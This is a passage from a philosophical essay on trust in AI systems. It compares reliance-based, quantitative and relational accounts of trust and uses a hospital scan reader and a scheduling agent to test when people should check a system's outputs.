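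*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) gives an argument that would support them. A recording played in court and a witness may produce the same words, but only the witness is governed by the norms of testimony. Similarly, a program may produce what a norm requires without being governed by it. The paper argues that the resemblance breaks down in unfamiliar situations, under deliberate attack, and when the system's objectives conflict.

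Kelp and Simion can reply that they never said the norm binds the machine. In Hawley's example, her partner could predict every night that she would cook dinner, but unless she had committed to it, he could not complain that she ought to have done so. Kelp and Simion suggest that trust goes with expectations about what ought to happen, and that an artefact's function is enough to justify them. The radiologist predicts that the scan reader will find collapsed lungs, but it is also supposed to find them, and would be even if it had started to miss most of them. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026), which also draws on Hawley, adds that commitments usually bring obligations but that these need not be moral.

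The courtroom recording fits this reply well. It is supposed to reproduce what somebody said, even though it isn't a witness, and it fails to do so if someone has secretly edited it. A judge can sensibly ask whether it is trustworthy as a record. The reply therefore succeeds if a thing is trustworthy whenever it meets the standards that apply to it, but fails if a trustworthy thing must also be answerable for falling short of them, because nobody can demand an explanation or an apology from a recording. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues clearly mean the more demanding idea, since they say that breaches of trust warrant reactions such as feeling betrayed.

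Kelp and Simion think the less demanding idea is closer to how people talk. Drivers say they trust a well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's wreck, and anyone who denies that this is trust has to explain why so many people are mistaken. They also doubt that trust requires any risk of betrayal, because believers trust in God even though a perfectly good and all-powerful God could not betray them.

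### A separate notion of trust for machines

The objection does not hold if trust in machines need not closely resemble trust in people. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) argue this in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, in reply to Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group, who called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". They hold that there are two notions of trust with a common core. In both, the trustee's reliability is necessary but not sufficient, and trust gives some assurance to a person at risk.

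Someone who climbs a rickety ladder while a colleague holds it relies on the colleague's attention and also on his moral obligation not to let the climber fall on purpose. Zanotti and colleagues say that with AI, the extra assurance comes from things like fairness, transparency, human oversight and respect for the user's autonomy. Their example is programs that detect skin cancer, some of which have matched or beaten doctors in tests but do significantly worse on dark skin. A critic could answer that these programs are simply less reliable for some patients. That answer is less convincing for oversight or transparency, since a program could be accurate for everyone and have neither.

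Zanotti and colleagues choose their notion of trust for the advantages it should bring to the regulation of AI. Kelp and Simion also appeal to usefulness. They want an account on which it can be rational to trust programs that diagnose certain cancers much better than doctors do, because patients may not benefit from these programs if people are unwilling to trust them. Usefulness is a good reason to adopt a definition, but it doesn't show that trusting a scan reader and trusting a friend have anything important in common. This matters more for Kelp and Simion, who offer one account of trustworthiness for both, than for Zanotti and colleagues, who say that the two are different.

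Defenders of trust in machines also disagree about which things qualify. Zanotti and colleagues don't want a special notion of trust for lifts or thermostats, since these are less autonomous and less opaque than AI and make fewer weighty decisions. Nguyen includes ropes and the ground. Coeckelbergh, whose "quasi-trust" Ryan called misplaced, requires even less of a machine's inner workings. Zanotti and colleagues describe his account as one of "virtual trust", which depends on whether a robot appears trustworthy. But appearances would not help the radiologist on the night another maker's product replaced the usual scan reader, because it sent its flags in the same format.

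### What people apply to machines

The way people ordinarily talk about trust is some evidence of what trust is. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) describes how Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman started from the many words for trust and distrust and studied how ordinary people use and understand them. The words fell into four groups, which became the subscales of their measure: reliable and capable, which make up performance trust, and sincere and ethical, which make up moral trust. People usually care about both kinds when they deal with other people, but mostly about performance when they deal with machines.

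Wood thinks moral trust can matter for machines too. One weapon might find and hit enemy vehicles almost every time but take no account of civilians nearby. Another might strike less dependably because its designers made it hold back when the risk to civilians was high. Wood says it would be a mistake to rate the two on a single scale of trustworthiness.

Both sides can use Malle and Ullman's findings. People apply a range of trust words to machines, which supports Kelp and Simion's point about cars. But those words are mostly about performance, and Ryan would say that performance trust is just reliance. A study of how people use words can't settle which of those uses philosophers should count as trust.

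### Dogs and their handlers

Nathan Wood proposes thinking of people who work with opaque AI systems as handlers rather than users. His main examples are military, but he also has medicine in mind. Armies have long worked with dogs, whose minds nobody can inspect and who sometimes disobey. Handlers trust their dogs anyway because they know them well. A dog's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why dogs behave as they do. Similarly, pilots and tank commanders can sense that something is wrong with a machine before they can say what it is.

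This familiarity takes work, because a person has to know how a dog was trained to know what to expect of it. A hunting retriever and a guide dog will both bring back an object when told to fetch, but the retriever will bolt for it, while the guide dog will look after its owner first. Wood therefore wants handlers to take part in an AI system's training, see the data and the mistakes, and try to trick or break the system. They should also be there when technicians repair it and have some say over retraining. In return, they are responsible for what the system does, just as a dog handler who decides to take off the muzzle is responsible for what the dog does.

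Wood wants handlers to view AI systems as partners because people who see an unpredictable system as a mere tool are likely to be careless with it. He does not claim that these systems are agents.

He admits that the comparison fails in several ways. A dog's mistake affects one place, but a networked AI system can spread the same mistake across many machines. Dogs err out of fear or frenzy, usually in particular circumstances, whereas an AI system's error may come from bad or poisoned data and point to a much wider fault. It is also unclear how an AI system could be sincere, and handlers may not believe programmed displays of sincerity. Affection can also be a problem, because armies want soldiers to be able to sacrifice a machine, and one bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

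The scan reader also differs from a dog in that its user doesn't see it change. A dog changes with age and training, but its handler is usually there to see it. The radiologist has no part in the monthly retraining, and each update can make her sense of the system's mistakes outdated. Wood says that nobody can buy a trained dog and expect it to obey a stranger. After each update, the radiologist is in much the same position as that buyer, but she sees no sign of it in how the system behaves.

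### When the trusted thing changes unseen

Nguyen recognizes that this kind of trust is dangerous. Google Search consists of modules from thousands of sources, all open to constant revision, so it might change without its users knowing. If they have made it part of their own agency, that part of their agency changes too. He describes a new kind of gullible person, who is too quick to build new technology into her life, even though she does not believe everything people say. The host of a Prindle Institute interview with him adds that such trust puts people at the mercy of large companies.

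Trust itself makes change harder to notice, because a trusting person dismisses minor doubts, and minor doubts may be all that a slightly worse update gives her. A climber can dismiss minor doubts about her rope fairly safely, because it wears out gradually and she can inspect it and remember what it has been through. The radiologist can't see what has changed inside the scan reader. If the June version finds fewer collapsed lungs in children, the scans it misses will come back without a flag, just as a healthy child's scan does.

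Boyd (2024), in *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?*, argues that people stop questioning devices such as alarm clocks because the devices are predictable, and that chatbots are not predictable because they give people new and surprising information. That can't be quite right, because people trust a thermometer without knowing what it will read. They need to predict how often it will be right. People can do this for a program that reads scans, even though every scan is new, but only until an update changes its error rate.

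*Caveat Usor* proposes that people combine unquestioning trust with vigilance, a readiness to suspend that trust temporarily if signs of malfunction appear. Vigilance does not include actively looking for such signs, which would be incompatible with trusting. It would help if the scan reader began flagging dozens of healthy patients, but it would do little if the scan reader failed to flag sick ones, because someone has to look for those cases.

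That person need not be the radiologist. Her hospital could have a separate team reread a sample of unflagged scans after every update, so that she could go on acting on individual results without questioning them. Nguyen's account allows for this because it separates general questions about a thing from doubts about each thing it does. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, refines this account by concluding that people trust someone or something to do a task in a context, and that the unquestioning attitude should not extend beyond that context. He lent his car to a friend who had learned to drive in the suburbs, and who then drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns went on trusting him to drive alone near home but not in the city.

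The radiologist could treat the version as part of the context. She would trust the May release to find collapsed lungs in adults, and hold off on the June release until the team had checked it. But she can only do this if the maker announces its updates. Otherwise neither she nor the team knows when to start asking questions again, and she trusts the new version because of how the old one performed.

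## The view that trust is reliance with less checking

The third view treats trust as a measurable property of reliance, and holds that people trust more when they rely with less checking. A hospital manager, for example, can track how many of a scan reader's results a radiologist still rereads, and expect that number to fall as trust grows. She can do this without deciding whether the radiologist's attitude counts as real trust. Because the view doesn't require the trustee to have goodwill or obligations, it applies in the same way to a colleague, a scan reader and a scheduling agent.

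### From a probability to a decision about checking

The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" with which one agent expects another to perform some action. He adds that the agent makes this estimate before it can monitor the action, and that the other's action affects its own. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reads this definition as making trust a quantity instead of a relation. In this sense, a radiologist who thinks a scan-reading system is right 98% of the time trusts it more than a colleague who puts the figure at 90%.

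To decide when to stop checking, the radiologist needs to know how much time a check takes and how much harm an error does, as well as a probability. Suppose that rereading a scan takes 1 unit of staff time and finds every error, and that an undetected error does harm equivalent to 30 units. If the scan reader gets a fraction e of its scans wrong, an unchecked scan does 30e units of harm on average. Rereading is worthwhile only if 30e is greater than 1, which means an error rate above 1/30, or about 3.3%. At an error rate of 5%, the average harm is 1.5 units, so she should reread the scan. At 2% it is 0.6 units, so she should stop checking.

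If good results bring her estimate of the error rate down from 5% to 2%, she trusts the scan reader more in two senses, because she expects more of it and checks it less. But how much she should check also depends on how bad an error would be. On a ward for newborn babies, an undetected error might cost 100. The threshold there is 1%, so she should keep checking at 2%, even though her opinion of the system is the same on both wards. By Gambetta's definition, she trusts it equally on both, but a count of rereads would suggest that she trusts it much less on the newborn ward.

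### Taddeo's account of e-trust

In *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010), the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo ties trust to the effort it saves. She devised her account for artificial agents in a distributed system, such as a marketplace where programs buy and sell goods, and calls trust between them "e-trust". People trust for many reasons, some psychological, but an artificial agent decides whom to trust by criteria that its designer set or that it learned under the designer's rules. Taddeo also assumes that her agents are fully rational, with consistent preferences that they always act on.

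Such an agent first assesses whether another is trustworthy. It divides the other's successes at similar tasks by its attempts and compares the result with a threshold. The designer can fix this threshold, or the agents can derive it from average performance in the system. It must be high enough that handing over the task is better than doing it oneself. Suppose 970 of the scan reader's last 1,000 urgent flags were genuine, and the scheduling agent's threshold is 95%. The scheduling agent then counts the scan reader as trustworthy, but only for urgent flags. It need not have dealt with the scan reader before, because it can use results that others recorded. If there is no record, the two can still work together without e-trust, as Robinson Crusoe and Friday did at first.

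Taddeo defines e-trust as a second-order property of a first-order relation between agents. If A buys goods g from B, the first-order relation is the purchase, written P(A, B, g), and e-trust is a property of that purchase, written T(P(A, B, g)). The purchase has this property if A rationally selects B for its trustworthiness and so reduces its own effort and commitment. A saves effort by neither doing the task itself nor supervising B. In the hospital, the scan reader could pass a flag to the scheduling agent without trust if the scheduling agent then had another program reread the scan. With trust, the scheduling agent moves the patient at once.

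Taddeo argues that trust can't be a relation, T(A, B), separate from the purchase. If it were, a buyer who trusted a seller on eBay would also have to trust him to be a good lawyer or astronaut. This doesn't follow, because a relation can include a task, as in "A trusts B to sell honestly". The better reason for her definition is that it focuses on how trust changes the purchase, which an observer can measure.

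Taddeo measures the level of e-trust with the equation y = (1 − 2x)³, where x is the share of its resources that the trustor uses and y is its trust. An agent that uses none of its resources has a trust of 1, one that uses a tenth has 0.51, one that uses half has 0, and one that uses them all has −1, which is complete distrust. The exponent can be any odd number and is higher in friendlier settings, where the same amount of supervision indicates less trust. With an exponent of 5, an agent that uses a tenth of its resources has a trust of 0.33. She doesn't explain how to choose the exponent, so her equation is better for ranking levels of trust within one setting than for measuring them.

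Taddeo extends the account to people by dropping the requirement that they choose rationally. In her example, one customer trusts a bank to pay her bills because she has read reviews, met an employee and seen it pay on time. Another picks a bank indiscriminately because he doesn't want to think about bills. Both delegate the task without supervising it, so Taddeo says both trust their banks.

Taddeo, in *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*, warns that people can check too little and "trust and forget" a technology until something goes badly wrong. Her example is COMPAS, a program used in the United States to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, it had wrongly classed 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. She thinks on-screen warnings can help, but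 that societies also need rules on transparency, human oversight and liability.

### A formula for the intensity of trust

Taddeo's curve measures only the trustor's effort. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, also consider what the trustor expects to gain. In their terms, X relies on Y for a limited time to achieve a goal they both have. Kant's neighbours did not rely on him in this sense, because he did not intend to help them set their clocks. Since the account is meant to cover machines too, the scan reader's "goal" can only be the task it performs.

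For Loi and colleagues, monitoring includes stepping in when something goes wrong, but they count only what X plans at the start, and write its cost as m. Looking into Y's reputation before choosing Y doesn't count. They call X's expected gain the "stakes":

S = pG − (1 − p)L

Here G is what X gains if Y succeeds, L is what X loses if Y fails, and p is X's own estimate of the chance of success. This estimate usually rises with m, because X expects Y to do better under supervision. How p depends on m is what they call Y's perceived reliability. They then define trust as a property of reliance with positive stakes that satisfies two axioms:

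- If perceived reliability stays the same, X trusts Y less the more X monitors Y.
- If monitoring stays the same, X trusts Y more the greater the stakes.

The second axiom holds G and L fixed, so the stakes can rise only because X thinks better of Y.

Many formulas would fit these axioms. Loi and colleagues assume that trust, t, falls as monitoring, m, increases, at the rate dt/dm = −t^q/S, where the number q controls how fast trust falls. Higher stakes make trust fall more slowly. If q is 2, the solution is t = 1/(1 + I), where I is the integral of 1/S from no monitoring up to the planned amount. Trust is then 1 with no monitoring and approaches 0 as monitoring increases.

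Their example is Claire, a chief executive whose staff are working on a project. She stands to gain $150,000 if it succeeds and lose $100,000 if it fails. Without monitoring, she would put the chance of success at 60%, which makes the stakes $50,000. Loi and colleagues assume that her confidence rises linearly with her spending on monitoring. She plans to spend $65,000, which raises her confidence to 86% and the stakes to $115,000. The integral is the natural logarithm of 115,000/50,000, or about 0.83. Her trust is 1/1.83, which is 55% of full trust. Claire is fairly sure the project will succeed, but much of her confidence comes from the monitoring.

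The figure of 55% is imprecise because it depends on q. If q were close to 1 instead of 2, the same numbers would give 43%. Loi and colleagues would estimate q by asking Claire how much she would trust her staff at two low levels of monitoring, so they need her to put numbers on her trust before they can measure it. The formula also gives a trust of 1 to anyone who does no monitoring and expects to gain on balance. If Claire left her staff alone, her trust would be 1 whether she put their chance of success at 60% or 95%.

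Loi and colleagues advise against comparing levels of trust across contexts, where a context includes the possible gains and losses and the resources supervision takes. So we can't use their measure to tell whether the radiologist trusts the scan reader less on the newborn ward than she does elsewhere.

### Ferrario's pulmonologist

Ferrario starts from the idea that people who rely on AI want its outputs to serve their purpose, don't want to waste resources, and want their reliance to rest on what the system can really do. He calls reliance that meets these expectations appropriate, efficient and calibrated.

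His example is Bob, a pulmonologist in a busy city hospital who uses an AI system to help decide whether X-rays show COVID-19. Bob relies on it appropriately if he follows its predictions when they are correct and his own judgement when they are not. He has become good at this, but his colleagues do it just as well with far less time and effort. Bob compares the system's documentation with the latest research, and interrupts other doctors on their rounds to ask for second opinions. He has even had a data engineer build an interface that shows the model's retraining schedule. When his colleagues tease him, he replies that "you can never be too sure".

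Ferrario counts this difference in efficiency as a difference in trust. He holds that reliance always involves some trust, so even the radiologist who uses the system under orders and rereads every scan trusts it a little.

Bob could also rely on the system appropriately by accident. His reliance is calibrated only if it results from a correct assessment of the system's capabilities, such as accuracy, safety, robustness and fairness. Ferrario defines a system's trustworthiness as the capability that gives people reasons to rely on the system with high levels of trust. Studying his interface lowers Bob's trust for now, but what he learns may justify checking less later.

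### Relying too much and too little

In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automated systems, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. They call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

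In the checking example, the radiologist loses more if she misjudges the error rate in either direction. If she thinks it is 2% when it is really 5%, she stops checking and loses 1.5 per scan instead of 1. If she thinks it is 5% when it is really 2%, she spends 1 per scan on checks instead of losing 0.6 by not checking.

Lee and See also say that trust has poor resolution when large differences in capability change it only slightly. Suppose one scan reader has an error rate of 2% and another has a rate of 10%, but the radiologist guesses 2% and 3%, so she will check neither. Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it distinguishes between the things a system does, as three-place trust does.

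More recent experiments look at individual decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 of them. In this research, over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Ten of the studies judged reliance mainly by people's final decisions. This method can record over-reliance where there was none, for example when a radiologist and a program independently make the same mistake.

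Ten other studies avoided this problem by examining cases where people and AI disagreed. Participants usually made their own decision first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. "Relative AI reliance" concerns people who were wrong at first and switched to the correct advice, while "relative self-reliance" concerns people who were right at first and kept their answer when the advice was wrong. The remaining two studies examined whether the AI's influence on people was beneficial or harmful.

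Raees and Papangelis conclude that people's ratings of their own trust don't show whether they rely on AI appropriately. Someone may rate a system highly just because it agrees with her. They report that pushing people to think harder about the AI's advice tended to help, while showing them its uncertainty had no effect. But 20 of the 22 studies recruited laypeople or crowd workers, and few followed how reliance develops over time, so the studies are weak evidence of how a radiologist, for example, treats a program she has used for years.

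Judging each decision separately can also make a sensible policy look bad. At an error rate of 2%, the radiologist should leave the scans unchecked and accept a wrong result on one in fifty. Each accepted error counts as over-reliance, although preventing these errors would not have been worth the checking required. Ferrario accepts that calibrated reliance will sometimes be inaccurate, because AI systems use probabilistic methods to make predictions.

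### Trust and cooperation in an evolutionary model

Checking less is risky if the other party might take advantage. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, modelled when checking less is worthwhile. They object that game theorists often treat cooperation as a sign of trust, which makes it impossible to ask whether trust increases cooperation.

In their model, two players play an average of 50 rounds, each cooperating or defecting in every round. They get 1 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. The payoffs when only one defects depend on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. In the Stag Hunt, it is best to cooperate if the other player does, but risky if he might not. In the Snowdrift game, it is best to do the opposite of the other player. In most of the runs, a player loses 0.25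 each time he finds out what his partner did.

Some players always cooperate, and some always defect. Others play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. They have to monitor every round, which lowers their payoff. The trusting strategy begins like tit-for-tat. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set margin of three, it cooperates every round and checks the partner's move only a quarter of the time. If it catches a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently. An exploiting strategy cooperates until it has won trust and then defects. The model has 100 players, who tend to copy strategies that score higher than their own.

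Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate for 50 rounds score 37.5 each after deductions for checking, while two trusting players score about 46.3. But a trusting player takes about four rounds, on average, to detect that a partner has started to defect.

Perret and colleagues found that the trusting strategy was common in all three games, despite the exploiters. Adding the trusting and exploiting strategies increased cooperation when the temptation to defect was high, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It made little difference in the Stag Hunt, because players who always cooperate do well there without checking. Trust can therefore be common without increasing cooperation. When players sometimes defected by mistake, trust increased cooperation in the Stag Hunt too, because trusting players overlooked mistakes in rounds they didn't check, while tit-for-tat players retaliated.

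The model is limited because players can never regain lost trust and the rules for when to check are fixed in advance. But Perret and colleagues suggest that researchers could measure trust by how often people pay to check on a partner. Researchers have also tried this method on language models.

In the model, players count as trusting only if they check less because they have seen their partner cooperate. Players who always cooperate don't count, even though they never check on anyone. Loi and colleagues' formula, by contrast, gives its highest score to anyone who expects to gain and doesn't monitor. The model's requirement is more sensible, because people can have many reasons for not checking.

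### When people check for other reasons

A radiologist near the end of a night shift may stop rereading scans because she is exhausted. Her opinion of the scan reader hasn't improved, but each reread now takes more effort. If a reread takes 2 units of effort instead of 1, the error rate above which she checks doubles to 6.7%, so she stops checking a system with an error rate of 5%. Someone counting her rereads might conclude that she had come to trust the system more. Lee and See warned that treating trust as behaviour can confuse its effects with those of workload and self-confidence. They also mention operators who trust an automated system but don't have time to switch it on.

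Loi and colleagues can reply that their measure includes expectations as well as checks. They discuss someone who has to rely on a partner with a bad record and can do little to monitor him, and say that her trust is low because she expects little of him. Their formula only partly supports this. It doesn't apply if she expects to lose on balance, but if she expects even a small gain and does no monitoring, it implies that she trusts him fully. They also accept that circumstances can sometimes lead a person to place high trust in someone she doesn't consider very trustworthy.

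A better test would keep the effort of checking fixed and measure whether people check less as the trustee's record improves. That would mean comparing how much the radiologist checks on nights when she is equally tired.

People may even check less because a trustee is bad at his job. Loi and colleagues imagine a worker who forgets or ignores corrections, so supervising him wastes money. If he became more conscientious, it would be worth supervising him more. For this reason, they don't define trustworthiness by how little monitoring someone needs.

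Required audits cause the opposite problem. Bob's hospital makes him run checks and record the reasons for his treatment decisions, however confident he is in the system. Ferrario replies that Bob's trust can still grow, because it depends on his confidence as well as how much he monitors the system. But Bob would still count as trusting the system less than he would if the hospital dropped its policy, even though he didn't choose it. A better measure would exclude checks the trustor would skip if allowed.

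### Whether the view leaves out trust

Some critics will say that this view describes reliability, and the effort people make to compensate for a lack of it, but leaves out trust. Ryan already says that accounts based on prediction describe only reliance. The view also gives betrayal no special role. Taddeo mentions the risk that a trustee will betray the trustor, but her model does not distinguish betrayal from any other failure.

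Loi and colleagues have a partial answer, because their measure of trust differs from reliability. Claire, for example, thinks that her staff have an 86% chance of success, but her trust in them is only 55%. Ferrario answers that the critics take their standard from relations between people, where it is disputed, and that they have to defend their choice to apply it to machines.

The objection is harder to answer when checks are free. In the radiologist's calculation, the threshold is the cost of a check divided by the cost of an undetected error. If checking costs nothing, she should check whenever an error is possible. But a woman who trusts her husband doesn't read his messages just because he has left his phone unlocked. The philosopher Arnon Keren argues that reasons for trusting people are also reasons against monitoring them. Loi and colleagues agree that someone's conscientiousness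 can silence reasons for checking instead of outweighing them, but they don't try to explain this by costs and gains. Their formula can measure how much less a trusting person checks, but it can't explain why she would refuse a free check.

This matters less for machines. The husband could reasonably feel hurt if his wife read his messages, but nobody wrongs the scan reader by rereading its scans. If another program could recheck them at no cost, the hospital should use it, however much its radiologists trusted the first one. Ferrario admits that nobody has systematically tested the quantitative framework, and he expects that some philosophers will always model trust in AI on trust between people. He suggests that trust in AI may eventually have to "pass the torch to reliance".

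## Whether trusting a system is more basic than trusting it to do something

Suppose the hospital's scheduling agent runs on a general-purpose language model. For a year it has moved urgent patients up the queue and reserved operating theatres, with few mistakes. Then a burst pipe closes a ward at night, and the manager on duty wonders whether to let the agent choose twelve patients to transfer to another hospital, a task nobody has tested it on.

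Her decision depends partly on whether she has spent the year trusting the agent itself or only trusting it to do certain jobs. Choosing patients isn't one of those jobs, but if she has trusted the agent itself, her trust may already cover it, whether or not the agent deserves that trust. Philosophers disagree about which kind of trust is basic, meaning that it explains the other.

### Trust with a named task

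Most philosophers treat the three-place form, "A trusts B to do X", as basic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hawley derives the two-place form, "A trusts B", from it, so that trusting someone means relying on her to meet whatever commitments she has. Russell Hardin treats trust in a person as shorthand for trusting her to do many particular things.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues apply the three-place form to machines. They define a user's trust in an AI model as trust that some contract will hold. A contract can be any explicit or implicit understanding of what the system should do, such as giving correct answers or keeping patients' data private. The user must also stand to lose something if the contract fails.

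On this account, a system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract, and trust in the system is warranted only if this ability causes the trust. If a radiologist trusts the scan reader because its maker has an impressive website, her trust is unwarranted even if the scan reader is excellent, because she would trust it just as much if it were bad. Warranted trust can come from the system's reasoning, if the user can follow it and finds it sound, or from its behaviour, such as its results on a test.

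This advice is useful to a hospital buying a scan reader, because the hospital has to write down what it wants the system to do before it can test it. It is less useful on the night of the flood, because the agent's record is evidence about a contract to make bookings. The manager can write a new contract, such as "choose twelve patients who can travel safely", but she has no record of how the agent performs under it. She could read the agent's reasons for each choice, if she has time and knows enough medicine to judge them. She could also say that the agent was always under an implicit contract to use good judgement, but that contract is too vague for anyone to have tested.

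### Faulkner's case for general trust

Contrary to the usual view, Faulkner (2015) argues in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic* that people trust someone to do something (three-place trust) because they trust that person, or because they are generally trusting. He calls three-place trust "contractual", meaning only that it is trust to do a particular task. In his view, it combines the act of relying on someone with the attitude behind that act, whereas trusting a person is purely an attitude. Karen Jones had already objected that three-place analyses miss a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines. She called it "basal trust", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*.

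Trusting someone can't mean trusting her to do everything, because nobody trusts anyone that far. Faulkner argues that it doesn't mean trusting her to do some shorter list of things either, because no particular thing has to be on the list. If I trust my sister, I must be willing to rely on her for something, but it could be money, secrets or childcare.

Noonan (2021), in *No Trust is Hybrid*, replies that the context determines what someone is being trusted to do. When he says he trusts his son, he means that he trusts him to do a significant range of things for the family's well-being, such as giving Noonan a lift.

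Noonan also denies that three-place trust has to include an act of reliance. He might trust a seller to deliver because he knows the seller is reliable, yet never buy anything from him. In another case, a friend who needs to feel needed offers to bring the drinks to a party. The host doesn't need the help but accepts to avoid hurting him, and trusts him to bring the drinks without relying on him. For Noonan, trusting someone to do something means believing that they are committed to it and will do it because they recognise that commitment. On this account, all three forms of trust are attitudes, and Noonan sees no reason why general trust can't derive from trust on particular tasks.

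Faulkner also appeals to babies, who can have confidence in their mothers but can't think about what their mothers have committed themselves to or how their mothers see their dependence. Noonan answers that a baby trusts his mother as a dog trusts its master to feed it, simply by believing that she will do certain things. His answer keeps the three-place form, but only by reducing the baby's trust to a prediction, which many philosophers would call mere reliance.

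Another of Faulkner's cases applies more directly to machines. A man set on a harmful plan asks for his friend's car keys, and the friend refuses. If being trustworthy meant doing whatever others trust you to do, the friend would have failed to be trustworthy, although he did the right thing. Faulkner concludes that trustworthiness corresponds to trust in a person, which is an expectation that he will act rightly, whatever that turns out to require. Noonan retells the story with a father and his teenage son, and says the father is trustworthy because he keeps his commitments, including one not to give his son the means to endanger himself.

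Suppose the manager names a patient for transfer, but his records show that he can't travel safely. A trustworthy agent would object. But if its contract only says to transfer the patients she names, objecting breaks the contract. The hospital could follow Noonan and add a commitment to protect patients, but it would then have to say how the agent should weigh that commitment against her instructions. The more general the hospital makes the commitment, the closer it comes to asking the agent to do the right thing.

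Noonan sets out only to show that Faulkner has not refuted the usual view, and he succeeds. He suggests that everything a person trusts someone to do, together with the context, settles whether she trusts him. Even if that is true, we still don't know which kind of trust explains the other. A full list of the loads a bridge could bear would settle whether it is strong, but it bears those loads because it is strong.

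This difference matters for untested tasks. If the manager's trust in the agent is only the sum of the tasks she trusts it with, that trust can't help her decide about a new one. If she trusts the agent in general, that could explain why she would give it the new task, but the trust needs some basis. An engineer who lets a heavier lorry cross a bridge can point to the steel and the design. The manager would need to know that the agent has stable dispositions, such as checking a patient's records before acting and asking when an instruction is unclear. Those dispositions would also have to persist through updates.

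### Trust, love and friendship

Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton think trust may be like love. They say hardly anyone would explain Antony's love for Cleopatra as love of her for one thing or another, and that the same is true of friendship. According to the encyclopedia, a defender of the three-place view can reply that trust is different. There is some reason to think so, since we can sensibly ask how far to trust a friend with money, but it would be odd to ask how far to love her with money.

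Fischer (2024), in *Faith, Trust, and Proportionate Resilience*, is sympathetic to the comparison with love, and suggests how general trust could still have limits. Antony can love Cleopatra without loving her spending habits. Fischer suggests that general trust may begin when people stop listing what they trust someone with and start listing exceptions. If the manager trusts the agent in this way, she has to ask whether there is a reason not to let it choose patients, whereas if she trusts it only with particular tasks, she has to ask whether there is a reason to let it.

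Fischer also explains why general trust may survive for one task and fail for another. Suppose A's trust in B has a strength of 0.8. That is more than enough for matters whose importance is between 0.4 and 0.6, so A will not easily give up her trust when she sees evidence against B. But it is barely enough for a matter whose importance is 0.8, where the same evidence might lead her to give it up. So the manager could trust the agent in general, let it rearrange next month's routine clinics for the first time, and still refuse to let it choose patients for transfer.

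Fischer thinks people also hold on to their trust because they value the relationship. This makes sense between friends, but it would be a mistake with the scheduling agent, because the manager has no relationship to protect by giving it the benefit of the doubt when its choices look wrong.

### Trust within a domain

Jason D'Cruz argues in *Trust within Limits* (2018) that the basic form of trust is "X trusts Y in domain D". This is a middle position, since a domain is wider than a task but narrower than everything a person might do. He thinks it explains how people who trust wisely can make fine distinctions about what they trust others with.

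Treating trust in a person as basic also helps to explain distrust. Faulkner points out that nobody speaks of distrusting someone "to" do something, and takes this as evidence that trust is basically an attitude toward a person. He adds that when trust in a person disappears, distrust takes its place. Someone who trusts her parents leaves her diary on the desk and presumes that they won't read it. If she can no longer presume this, she distrusts them.

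D'Cruz, in *Trust and Distrust*, replies that this shows only what happens when trust breaks down. He neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues with financial planning, because he has no evidence either way. Even someone who loses trust may end up undecided, for example if she learns that a person with an excellent record had no feasible choice but to be reliable. Similarly, the manager might discover that the hospital's booking software rejects any invalid booking, so the agent could hardly have gone wrong. She could then infer little about the agent from its record, but she would have no reason to distrust it.

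D'Cruz's domains cover some tasks that nobody has tested. If the manager trusts the agent with scheduling, she can trust it to book a new operating theatre on the day it opens. But it isn't clear whether choosing patients for transfer counts as scheduling. The agent would be deciding who goes where and when, as it does every day, but it would also be judging who is well enough to travel. It makes bookings using priorities that doctors have set, whereas to choose patients for transfer it would have to set some priorities itself. That difference seems a better way to set the limit of the domain than the ordinary use of the word "scheduling".

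People's trades and training give some idea of which tasks belong to the same domain. An electrician who can wire a kitchen can probably wire a bathroom, because both jobs draw on the same knowledge. We cannot assume that a language model's abilities are grouped in the same way. Two tasks that a hospital gives to the same member of staff may be very different for the model, and it may do one well and the other badly.

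Distrust spreads from one domain to another more easily than trust does. D'Cruz imagines distrusting someone with the wiring in his house but not with the plumbing. If that person offered to do the wiring and D'Cruz thinks they aren't up to it, he may suspect that they don't know the limits of their competence. He then has less reason to rely on their offer to do the plumbing too. If they offered to do the wiring because they don't care what happens to him, the distrust will spread much further.

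The hospital could therefore test a general-purpose agent by giving it tasks it can't do well and counting how often it declines or asks for help. If it accepts every task with equal confidence, the manager learns nothing when it accepts hers. If it usually recognises what it can't do, she has some evidence about tasks nobody has tried, which another hundred successful bookings would not give her.

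### Trusting someone in a role

Kelsall (2022) argues in *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’* that when philosophers analyse trust only as trusting someone to do something, they overlook trusting someone as a friend, for example. In Kelsall's case, John tells a secret to Charlie, whom he considers a close friend. Charlie keeps it, but only because John is rich and well connected. Charlie has done what John trusted him to do, but John would be hurt to learn why, and reluctant to trust him again, because he expects a friend to keep a secret out of goodwill.

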